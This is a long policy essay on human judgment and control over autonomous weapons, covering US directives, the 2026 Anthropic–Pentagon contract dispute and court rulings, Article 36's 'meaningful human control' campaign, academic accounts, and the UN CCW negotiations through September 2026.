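The Seoul text went further than the document from The Hague. It combined "judgment" with "control", which the United States accepted, and restored the sentence on human control of nuclear decisions. China had signed the vaguer Hague document but stayed out of this one. By 2026 the United States was staying out as well, though probably not because of the wording, since it has supported human responsibility and a clear chain of command all along.

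### Anthropic's limit and OpenAI's clause

Suppliers can also limit the use of AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a $200 million contract and had been the first developer to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

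In a statement in late February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons may prove critical for national defence. He objected that current AI models are not reliable enough to power them, and that without proper oversight the weapons could not exercise the judgment that trained troops show. He said the company had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted.

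The department replied that it had no interest in AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company would dictate how it makes operational decisions. The argument was that the law, Congress and the chain of command set the limits of military force, and that a supplier adding its own limits could leave a commander without a tool in the middle of an operation. The two sides largely agreed on what the military should do soon but strongly disagreed on who should decide. Anthropic's condition was stricter than American policy, since the directive lets officials approve the weapons that Anthropic ruled out.

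Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Thubron writes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this label, which the government more commonly applies to foreign adversaries.

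OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced its own agreement with the department within a day of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the department shared the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force". The full contract is not public, but OpenAI published the central clause, under which the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

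How much this clause adds depends on how many such cases exist. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow appropriate human judgment but does not require human control, and no American statute requires human control for conventional weapons. The clearest candidate is nuclear launch, where the statute uses the phrase "positive human actions". Read literally, the clause therefore adds little for conventional weapons. A broader reading would have to treat the directive's "judgment" as a kind of control, although the United States has argued for years that the two differ.

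As other safeguards, OpenAI offered to run its models only in the cloud, which it considered unsuitable for guiding a weapon in the field, and to keep its own security-cleared staff involved. It also said the contract refers to the law and policy in force at the time, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the contract. This is useful protection if the rules change, but the directive it preserves never contained a ban.

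### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. The federal court in northern California considered the one that defines supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August 2026 the court set the designation aside, finding that openly enforcing contract terms did not meet that definition. Judge Rita Lin also found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it.

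The appeals court in Washington, D.C., dealt with a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. It had already refused to suspend the label during the case, after weighing Anthropic's mainly financial loss against military procurement during an active conflict, as Thubron reports. On 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates the product's design by training its restrictions into Claude, and that the statute requires no bad motive. The question, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that honest and open enforcement of restrictions is not the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist a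 contractor.

The majority's reading would seem, oddly, to cover every developer, because they all train restrictions into their models. Anthropic made a similar point when it asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

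The courts decided whether the government may exclude a supplier for insisting on its own view of how much human control a weapon needs, and it currently may do so for work with the Pentagon. Neither ruling settled how much control is needed.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The June order made the government's position in the dispute general policy. It requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

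The order also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition doesn't mention a person, so another program could do the monitoring. A separate provision holds commanders accountable, but only after the fact and for the system as a whole.

The order gave the department 90 days, until early September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth. He worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment, and asked what would prevent this.

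Others wanted the definitions changed for different reasons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The present directive covers only weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets to an officer can fall outside it even if the officer approves nearly every recommendation. That gap is arguably more important than the missing minimum, since language models such as Claude are far more likely to help choose targets than to fly a drone.

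Military doctrine is moving in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revision that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts may be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future.

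The department does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December 2026, although the deadline had passed. Meanwhile, it was building an organisation to use the weapons, and on 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a date of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The planners intend to consult Congress about new powers by the end of December, and if Congress does not legislate, the secretary may delegate his existing authority. The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. The part that Vincent quotes does not mention human judgment.

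## Article 36 and the campaign for meaningful human control

The US government adopted "judgment" as its official term in its November 2012 directive. Five months later Article 36 published a competing phrase, "meaningful human control", for a demand that was already a few years old.

### Who asked for human control first

Four people founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of academics, in Sheffield in September 2009. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) asked states to discuss a ban on armed autonomous systems because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". It did not mention human control. A year later, an expert workshop in Berlin declared it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force and warned, near the end of its statement, of "the loss of human control" over security, lethal force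 and war. ICRAC dates the statement to October 2010, but a Moral Machines blog post, *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010), quoted it on 25 September. The workshop adopted the statement by majority vote, despite disagreements about ethics and strategy, and allowed exceptions where automation was long customary or protected people from immediate threats.

Mark Gubrud, who presented the first draft in Berlin, explained his reasoning in a personal essay on ICRAC's website, *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (Gubrud, 2012). He called his idea the "Principle of Human Control" and insisted that it was new and did not follow from the law of war. He argued that soldiers also misidentify people, and that commanders already accept some risk of error when they order an attack. If the only complaint about autonomous weapons were that they distinguish badly, the remedy would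 be to regulate them until they improved. In passing, he described missile defence as too fast for "meaningful human control", so the phrase was published before Article 36 adopted it as a demand.

Gubrud's essay is dated 19 November 2012, the day Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. Human Rights Watch (2024) calls it the first major civil society report on the dangers of removing human control from the use of force. *Losing Humanity* relied on the law that Gubrud thought insufficient, and found that machines attacking without further human intervention would be incompatible with the rules of distinction and proportionality. A machine that could tell fighters from civilians as well as a soldier can would weaken this legal objection but would not affect Gubrud's principle.

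Article 36 started from a contradiction in British policy. A defence minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note of 2011 called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, without a human decision. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) therefore asked the government to say what its promise meant. Somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, the group argued, so that alone can't be enough. It called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements:

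- *Information*: the operator and planners know the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects, and why any specific object has been suggested as a target.
- *Action*: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- *Accountability*: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The paper appeared on 23 April 2013, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched in London. Article 36 hosted the launch, according to its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

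### The argument of the 2016 papers

Article 36 developed the idea in two papers for the UN weapons talks in April 2016. Richard Moyes, its managing partner, wrote one and co-wrote the other with Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State universities. The joint paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in a substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it has to be of a certain quality.

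The word "meaningful" refers to the quality of control required but does not define it. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) calls "meaningful human control" a "placeholder" for the recognition that some control is necessary and that its parameters still need to be worked out. "Sufficient" or "adequate" could have served the same purpose. Moyes preferred "meaningful" because "appropriate" makes everything depend on context and "effective" refers only to results.

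The rest of Article 36's case is based on the law of war. The group argues that a machine never applies the law. A weapon programmed to strike certain heat patterns runs a process, and a commander has to anticipate the results. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war, places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the objective, choose the means, weigh the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and call the attack off if necessary. Article 36 concludes that a machine may not choose its own military objective, or move from one attack to the next, unless a person has made a legal judgment about each. Roff and Moyes add that this judgment belongs at the tactical level, the lowest at which the law requires one, so a general's order for the whole operation can't replace it. Better software would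 not weaken this argument, as it could the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters.

Its weak point is the word "attack", because one attack may include many strikes on many objects, and the law does not say how far apart they may be in space or time. Article 36 worries that autonomy will lead commanders to interpret the word so broadly that one decision covers days of strikes over a whole region. It thinks the national weapon reviews that some governments consider sufficient could not prevent this, because the weapons would be weakening the test that reviewers apply. It therefore wants a new international obligation for reviewers to apply.

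The 2016 papers also replaced the three requirements of 2013 with four "key elements":

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent to its practical users.
2. The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
3. A person judges and acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible.
4. People are accountable "to a certain standard", including those who produce and maintain the system.

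The 2016 version has a looser information requirement. The 2013 version required the operator to know why a specific object had been suggested as a target, while the 2016 version requires the commander to know the "target profile", meaning the kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets. A weapon that finds its target after launch could hardly meet the 2013 requirement, but it can meet the 2016 one.

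### Two missions for the same weapon

Loitering munitions are small aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and dive into it. The Harpy, a loitering munition already in service in 2014, attacks without a human approving the specific target, as UNIDIR noted. Suppose a commander has ten loitering munitions that recognise armoured vehicles by heat and shape. On Monday she sends them over four square kilometres of valley for half an hour, just after a reconnaissance drone has shown an enemy column there. On Tuesday she sends them over 1,000 square kilometres of farmland and villages for ten hours.

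The technology is identical on both days, but predictability also depends on the surroundings. Suppose that harmless objects the software could mistake for a tank, such as tractors with hot engines, appear in this countryside at a rate of one per 1,000 square kilometres per hour. Monday's mission covers 4 × 0.5 = 2 square-kilometre-hours, so the expected number of such objects is 0.002. Tuesday's covers 1,000 × 10 = 10,000, so the expected number is ten. The munitions may not find them all, but the risk is 5,000 times greater. Article 36 makes the same point without numbers, stating that in equally complex environments, more area and more time always mean less control.

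On both days the commander knows what she wants to destroy and what the munitions search for. On Monday she also knows what is in the valley, but on Tuesday she can't know which roads refugees will take in the eighth hour, or whether she will still want the vehicles destroyed by then.

The third element concerns timing. Monday's decision is at most half an hour old when a munition strikes, while Tuesday's may be ten hours old. Article 36 thinks that on long missions someone may need to be able to stop the weapon, which is impossible if the enemy jams the radio link. A built-in time limit would help, although UNIDIR asked whether such systems would reactivate themselves when the time ran out. Roff and Moyes leave a larger gap. They accept timely intervention by "another system, process, or human" and say that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. Read literally, this would allow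 a second computer to intervene, which is hard to reconcile with their second premise.

On paper, she is equally accountable for both days' strikes, since she signed both orders. But if a munition hits a tractor on Tuesday, she can say she could not have foreseen that strike. Article 36 would also object to the number of attacks made under a single legal judgment on Tuesday. Those strikes may hit unrelated vehicles thirty kilometres apart, while Monday's all fall on one column in one place.

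Monday's mission probably meets Article 36's elements and Tuesday's doesn't, but the elements don't settle whether a mission covering 50 square kilometres for two hours would. Article 36 raises a similar case, a group of fighting vehicles spread over an ever wider area, and admits that neither the law nor its own elements fix the point at which the commander knows too little. Its 2017 paper turns the elements into questions for weapon reviewers and suggests that a system with broad target profiles may need tighter limits on area and time. Reviewers could use this to weigh the breadth of target profiles against area and time, but each government would still choose its own limits.

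### How the phrase spread and changed

The first part of "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to be dropped was its ending, as UNIDIR noticed in 2014. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), written with Harvard's human rights clinic, defined the shorter phrase as control over selecting and engaging targets, though it still asked for control over individual attacks and "not simply overall operations". By then almost 30 governments had addressed human control at the Geneva talks. The memorandum looked for precedents in weapons law, and the best is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. It prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control after looking at who is there. Much the same device can therefore be legal or illegal depending on whether a person decides to set it off. The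 bans on biological and chemical weapons fit less well, because a person does choose the moment and the first target, and the problem is what the agent does afterwards.

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and her Harvard law students drafted the treaty proposal that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published as *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). It changed the object of control from "attack" to "the use of force". This wording would also cover the police, and because it regulates conduct, treaty drafters would not have to predict the technology. But control over each attack required a commander to make a new judgement every time. "The use of force" contains no such unit, so a government could argue that it controls the force used in an operation as a whole.

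The proposal partly makes up for this by dividing control into components. The decision-making components are understanding the surroundings and the system, and having enough time to deliberate. The technological ones include reliability and the ability to intervene after activation. The operational ones limit the duration, the area, the types of target, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the strike. No single component is sufficient, and the campaign left open which ones a treaty should require.

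The treaty would include a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control, prohibitions on weapons that by their nature lack it, and positive obligations for all other weapons. The campaign also suggested banning weapons that select people as targets, even those under meaningful human control, because such weapons reduce a person to data such as weight, heat or sound. Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2021) listed this ban among the treaty's elements, and Stop Killer Robots repeated it in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

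Despite its name, Stop Killer Robots would allow autonomous weapons against objects such as vehicles or missiles if users understand the weapons and limit the area and duration of their use. A munition that seeks vehicles might therefore be legal, but the same munition seeking infantry would not be. The coalition's policy page gives examples of weapons that its control-based ban would cover, such as one whose mission parameters can change during an operation without human approval.

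ICRAC wanted human control in both the design and the use of weapons. In Geneva in March 2019, Peter Asaro, one of its founders, said that the law of targeting governs what the operator must do, while the design must make a weapon incapable of operating without meaningful human control. This differs from the American reliance on design and testing, since Asaro wanted the design to make human control necessary during use.

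In October 2020 the same Human Rights Watch and Harvard team published *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, which draws on texts that are not about weapons. It uses a survey by researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center of 36 documents of AI principles, written by governments, companies and civil society. According to Human Rights Watch, 64% of the documents contain the principle of human control of technology and almost 90% contain non-discrimination. The report matches the treaty's components with these principles. For example, it pairs an operator's understanding of the weapon with "explainability", the demand that people can understand how a system reaches its results.

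The matches could help negotiators who need wording, but the percentages are much weaker support for the case. A company can promise human control over its products without taking a position on air defence, and few of the authors could bind an army even if they took one. The report's treaty precedents are stronger evidence, particularly the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them, without restricting lasers for eye surgery. Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers were a narrower class of weapon.

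### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about "meaningful human control" is that nobody agrees on what it means. Article 36 answers that any other adjective would be just as vague until states define the control they want, and it suspects that some diplomats dislike the phrase because it didn't come from governments. Article 36 is right about the adjective, but states would still have to agree on a definition. Human Rights Watch (2022) went further, claiming that the phrase is "widely understood" to require technology that is understandable, predictable and constrained in space and time. Those conditions exclude some weapons, such as one that may roam indefinitely, but they don't settle whether the time limit should be half an hour or ten hours.

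A related criticism is that the phrase is a slogan that hides disagreement. A delegate who thinks good design provides control and one who wants a person to approve every strike can both vote for it. Roff and Moyes largely accept this. They describe the agreement as broad, "if not necessarily in detail", and expect the final line to be a political choice. They value the phrase as a space for negotiation, because it directs states to the form of control they want. This is a good reason to open talks with the phrase but a poor reason to put it in a treaty without a definition, since each government would then decide for itself whether its weapons comply.

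Critics who know military practice object that people in the debate picture one operator facing one weapon. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, made this case in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Armed forces spread decisions about targets over many people and stages. A pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates that analysts, lawyers and a commander approved days earlier. The pilot knows little about the target, but people may have scrutinized the attack more closely than most. Paul Scharre likewise argued that many uncontroversial weapons would fail a set of minimum standards proposed at the UN talks in May 2014.

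Article 36 replies that the commander's information may come from a wider system, provided that it is at some point brought together in one informed judgment. Human Rights Watch says that control over the "use of force" covers decisions throughout the targeting process. Both replies cover the pilot who strikes a target that someone else has judged, but they work less well when software does much of the analysis. If analysts, lawyers and the commander each assume that another of them has checked the software's suggestion, the whole process may amount to the mere button-pressing that Article 36's second premise rejects as inadequate control.

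The American point about missile salvos is harder to answer. Gubrud wanted a ban but thought any credible treaty would have to exempt automatic defences that protect people from incoming weapons. His conditions were that the system should normally be off, that a crew should switch it on only after warning of an attack, and that people should supervise it continuously and be accountable for failing to intervene.

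### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Dutch-based philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what control consists of. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions if the mechanism that produces those actions responds to reasons and is their own. Sleepwalkers fail this test even though they move their own bodies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to a whole system, including the machine, its users and the institutions around them, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

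The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person in the loop. A remotely piloted drone can fail tracing if its operator doesn't really understand what the system does, while an automatic system can in principle pass both. Suppose a crew climbs out of its vehicle to surrender. The commander has a strong reason not to attack them, but the munition detects only heat and shape, so it strikes anyway and fails tracking. She could fix this by keeping a video link and aborting the strike, because the weapon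 would then respond to her reasons through her control.

The account explains why area and time matter, whereas Article 36 mostly just asserts that they do. The longer a mission lasts and the wider the area it covers, the more reasons against a strike will arise that the munition can't detect. But no weapon responds to every relevant reason, so someone must still decide which reasons a system has to track and how reliably. A weapon reviewer would find it difficult to test whether a system meets that standard.

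### Different levels for different uses

Daniele Amoroso, an Italian international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, took a more practical approach in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They doubt that one formula can suit every weapon, so they start with the purposes of human control. They identify three, which are to catch malfunctions before they harm civilians, to ensure that a court can hold someone responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to kill. They then use a scale from Noel Sharkey, another of ICRAC's founders, on which the human role shrinks from the first level to the fifth.

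| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that the software provides |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that the software has selected |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the software's choice |
| 5 | Nothing: the software selects and attacks |

If-then rules would determine which level of control on the scale applies to each use of a weapon, based on features such as whether the weapon is defensive, whether it targets people or objects, and where it operates. The strictest control would be the default, and states would have to agree on exceptions internationally. For example, a human veto alone might be acceptable for a purely defensive system that shoots down incoming projectiles.

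The model uses these features to set a minimum role for a person, whereas the American directive uses similar ones to decide which weapons skip senior review. The model is also stricter than Article 36's elements. Monday's munitions are at level 5, or level 4 if the commander can veto a strike, and they are hunting vehicles, so she would have to approve each target unless an exception had been agreed.

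A level of control, like a person's place in the loop, doesn't show whether the person has the time and information to use their power. Article 36 (2015) told British policymakers that control must be more than pressing a button "when instructed by a computer", and a rule that specified only the level would still allow that. The model would also be hard to negotiate, because states that could not agree on one general standard would have to agree on a list of exceptions, each covering weapons that some of them already own.

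## The UN weapons talks: agreeing on words for human control, 2014 to 2026

The NGO Article 36 could define meaningful human control on its own. At the UN talks in Geneva, all 128 parties to the CCW have to agree, so any one of them can block a sentence. The agreed wording therefore restricts autonomous weapons about as much as the states keen on them will accept, which is also about the least that states hoping for a ban will settle for.

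### Eleven principles, 2014 to 2019

In 2013 the parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 to compare views. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Any party may take part, and most speakers are diplomats. Acheson (2017), who follows the talks for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3* that participants at the first session were still occupied with terms such as "autonomy". She also noted that the experts on military effects were generally more enthusiastic about the weapons than those on law and ethics.

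In 2018 the group listed ten possible guiding principles. It added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties endorsed them all that November. Under the new principle, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that a weapon's use complies with the law. This interaction may take various forms at various stages of the weapon's life, and how much is needed depends on the operational context and on the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole. Other principles keep people responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also place the weapons within a chain of human "command and control", the only phrase in the principles that contains the word "control".

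The principle on interaction is easy to satisfy, since both the engineers who test a weapon and the operator who switches it on interact with it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded from the 2017 to 2019 sessions that states agreed autonomy in weapons must have limits but still disagreed about whether they needed new rules. None of the eleven principles defines those limits.

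A later summary by one of the group's chairs was more specific. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, the points the group considered as a possible basis for consensus included a duty on states to ensure that a human operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context". An engineer's tests would not meet that duty, because the operator or commander must know something about the place where the weapon will operate.

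### "Control" without "human", 2023

The group's report of May 2023 brought "control" into the agreed language. States accepted that control "with regard to" these weapons is needed to uphold compliance with international law. They didn't specify whose control, so delegates could accept the sentence whether they had in mind an operator watching a screen or well-tested software. The report also suggested limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation "when necessary".

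In November 2023 the parties asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" may be a treaty or a political declaration, so the mandate suited both governments that wanted binding rules and governments that opposed them. It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025, but it needed all three years.

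### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions from November 2024 and from March and May 2025. The drafts required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combined "judgment", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word campaigners want, and "context-appropriate" reassured states that reject a single standard for every weapon. Human Rights Watch, which had asked for meaningful human control for years, accepted the phrase as a "related concept" in a May 2025 statement without giving up its own wording (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

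The phrase did not settle the main disagreement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 whether people must always exercise control while the weapon selects and engages a target, or whether in some situations they can do so indirectly, for instance beforehand. If control beforehand is enough, a commander can satisfy the rule by choosing the area and time carefully, and need not act after that. If it isn't, someone must be able to step in while the weapon is operating.

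By December 2025 the draft accepted both possibilities. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), where LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems, one sentence makes the phrase a requirement. Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. The next paragraph lists measures by which states "should" ensure it:

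- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and the military gives due regard to ethical considerations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning;
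- timely deactivation, "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or neutralises itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

The draft's measures cover much of the same ground as Article 36's 2016 elements, but its use of "and/or" means that a weapon need not be recallable. A munition that destroys itself after ten hours would meet the fourth measure even if no one could stop it in the third hour. The draft also sets no maximum for area or time.

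The firmest rule in the December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and it doesn't mention human control. A commander who sends munitions to look for vehicles across a populated region for ten hours might well break that rule, whoever is supervising. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the Chair also moved the clause on judgement and control from the second part of the draft to the third. In the December version, the second part restates general law and the third contains prohibitions and requirements, so the move raised the clause's status, though its measures were still worded with "should".

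In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement in favour of moving to negotiations based on the draft (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 supporting states. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might not reach consensus because states still disagreed about how to ensure human control and what counted as an autonomous weapon.

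### "Control and human judgment", September 2026

The group met for the last time under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Early that week the Chair proposed reversing the phrase to read "control and human judgment". The UN has put recordings of the meetings online, and *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026) transcribes much of the debate that followed. The UN produced this transcript by automatic speech recognition and does not treat it as an official record. The software makes mistakes, such as writing "laws" for LAWS. Another UN transcript records the Chair presenting a requirement of "controlling human judgment", which is almost certainly "control and human judgment". Because of such errors, and because some delegates spoke through interpreters, the transcripts are good evidence of what each delegation argued but weaker evidence of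 its exact words.

In "human judgment and control", the word "human" describes both nouns, but in "control and human judgment" it describes only "judgment", so something other than a person might exercise the control.

Israel supported the change. Its delegate said that some might read the old phrase, presented as a single concept, as meaning ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. He conceded that other readings were possible, but thought the coupling "strongly invites" this one. In Israel's view, people may exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon, without supervising the weapon throughout its operation.

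The draft circulated in July had already dealt with that worry. According to Norway's delegate, it made clear that human judgement and control did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. Israel's other amendments show that it wanted more than this reassurance. It asked the group to delete a requirement that people determine, from an attack's anticipated effects, that the use of the weapon will comply with the law, arguing that existing law contains no such requirement. It also proposed that people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided that the use of LAWS will comply with applicable IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). This wording is close to circular, because control would be adequate whenever the weapon's use complied with the law, and any other use would already be unlawful.

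Ireland proposed that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate took this to imply constant human control and objected that in air defence a threat may arrive within seconds, leaving nobody time to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply the judgments the law demands to the weapon at the point it demands them. On Norway's reading, a crew that switches on a missile defence system during an attack need not approve each shot, while a commander whose weapon flies for hours may have to reconsider.

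The British delegate defended the new order on principle. She argued that states control their armed forces and weapons in many ways, of which human mechanisms are only one part, but that the judgment must stay human. Measures of control then carry out that judgment. For example, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, and limits on the weapon's area or duration of use put the commander's decision into practice.

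Pakistan objected that people also take those measures, by setting the area, the duration and the target profile and keeping the ability to switch the weapon off. "There is no other actor who would do these things", its delegate said. Writing "human" before only one of the two words could suggest that a machine could control itself.

When a weapon stops at the edge of its assigned area, Britain and Pakistan agree that the software stopped it and a person set the boundary. They disagree about a system that changes its own boundary. If control need not be human, a state could argue that such a system is still under control. This makes the measure on mission parameters more important than it looks. Israel wanted to loosen that measure too, barring only changes that would violate the law of war, because lawful updates might occur within preset limits without a person's involvement.

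The words "provided they determine" in the Chair's new sentence raised another difficulty. Pakistan pointed out that a state could meet the requirement by determining in good faith, before an attack, that the weapon would comply with the law, however little it could restrain the weapon afterwards. If a commander launched a ten-hour mission over a valley that was empty at dawn, and refugees entered it three hours later, her determination at dawn could be enough under the Chair's wording. Norway cited the duty of constant care in Article 57, which requires reassessment as circumstances change, and wanted people to remain able to act on a new judgment.

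According to one unconfirmed account, the United States proposed in March 2026 to replace "control" with "good faith human judgement and care". In September, Israel welcomed an American suggestion that people consider the relevant factors in good faith, based on information reasonably available at the time. Pakistan warned against a text that asks only for care and diligence, because a commander who acted diligently would then have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". By September, though, the United States had moved some way toward the word "control". It accepted that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon, and Pakistan welcomed that.

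Most of the states that preferred the old order, with judgment before control, gave it up. Greece accepted the new order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Canada accepted it on condition that people still determined how much control an attack needs. Norway called the old phrase "already a major concession" but was willing to consider reversing it if the surrounding package kept the essence of human control. Japan supported the new order, although it and the African states said that judgment comes before control, which would make the old order more logical.

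### The Red Cross: control over effects

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the existing law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Its delegate agreed with several states that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

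This position avoids the strongest objections from both sides. A crew can control the effects of a missile defence system over open sea without touching it, so the position allows for Singapore's example. But a commander can't control the effects of a munition that roams among villages for a day, even if she launched it with great care. The position's weakness is that it depends on how well someone can predict a weapon's effects, and states will disagree about that in any real attack.

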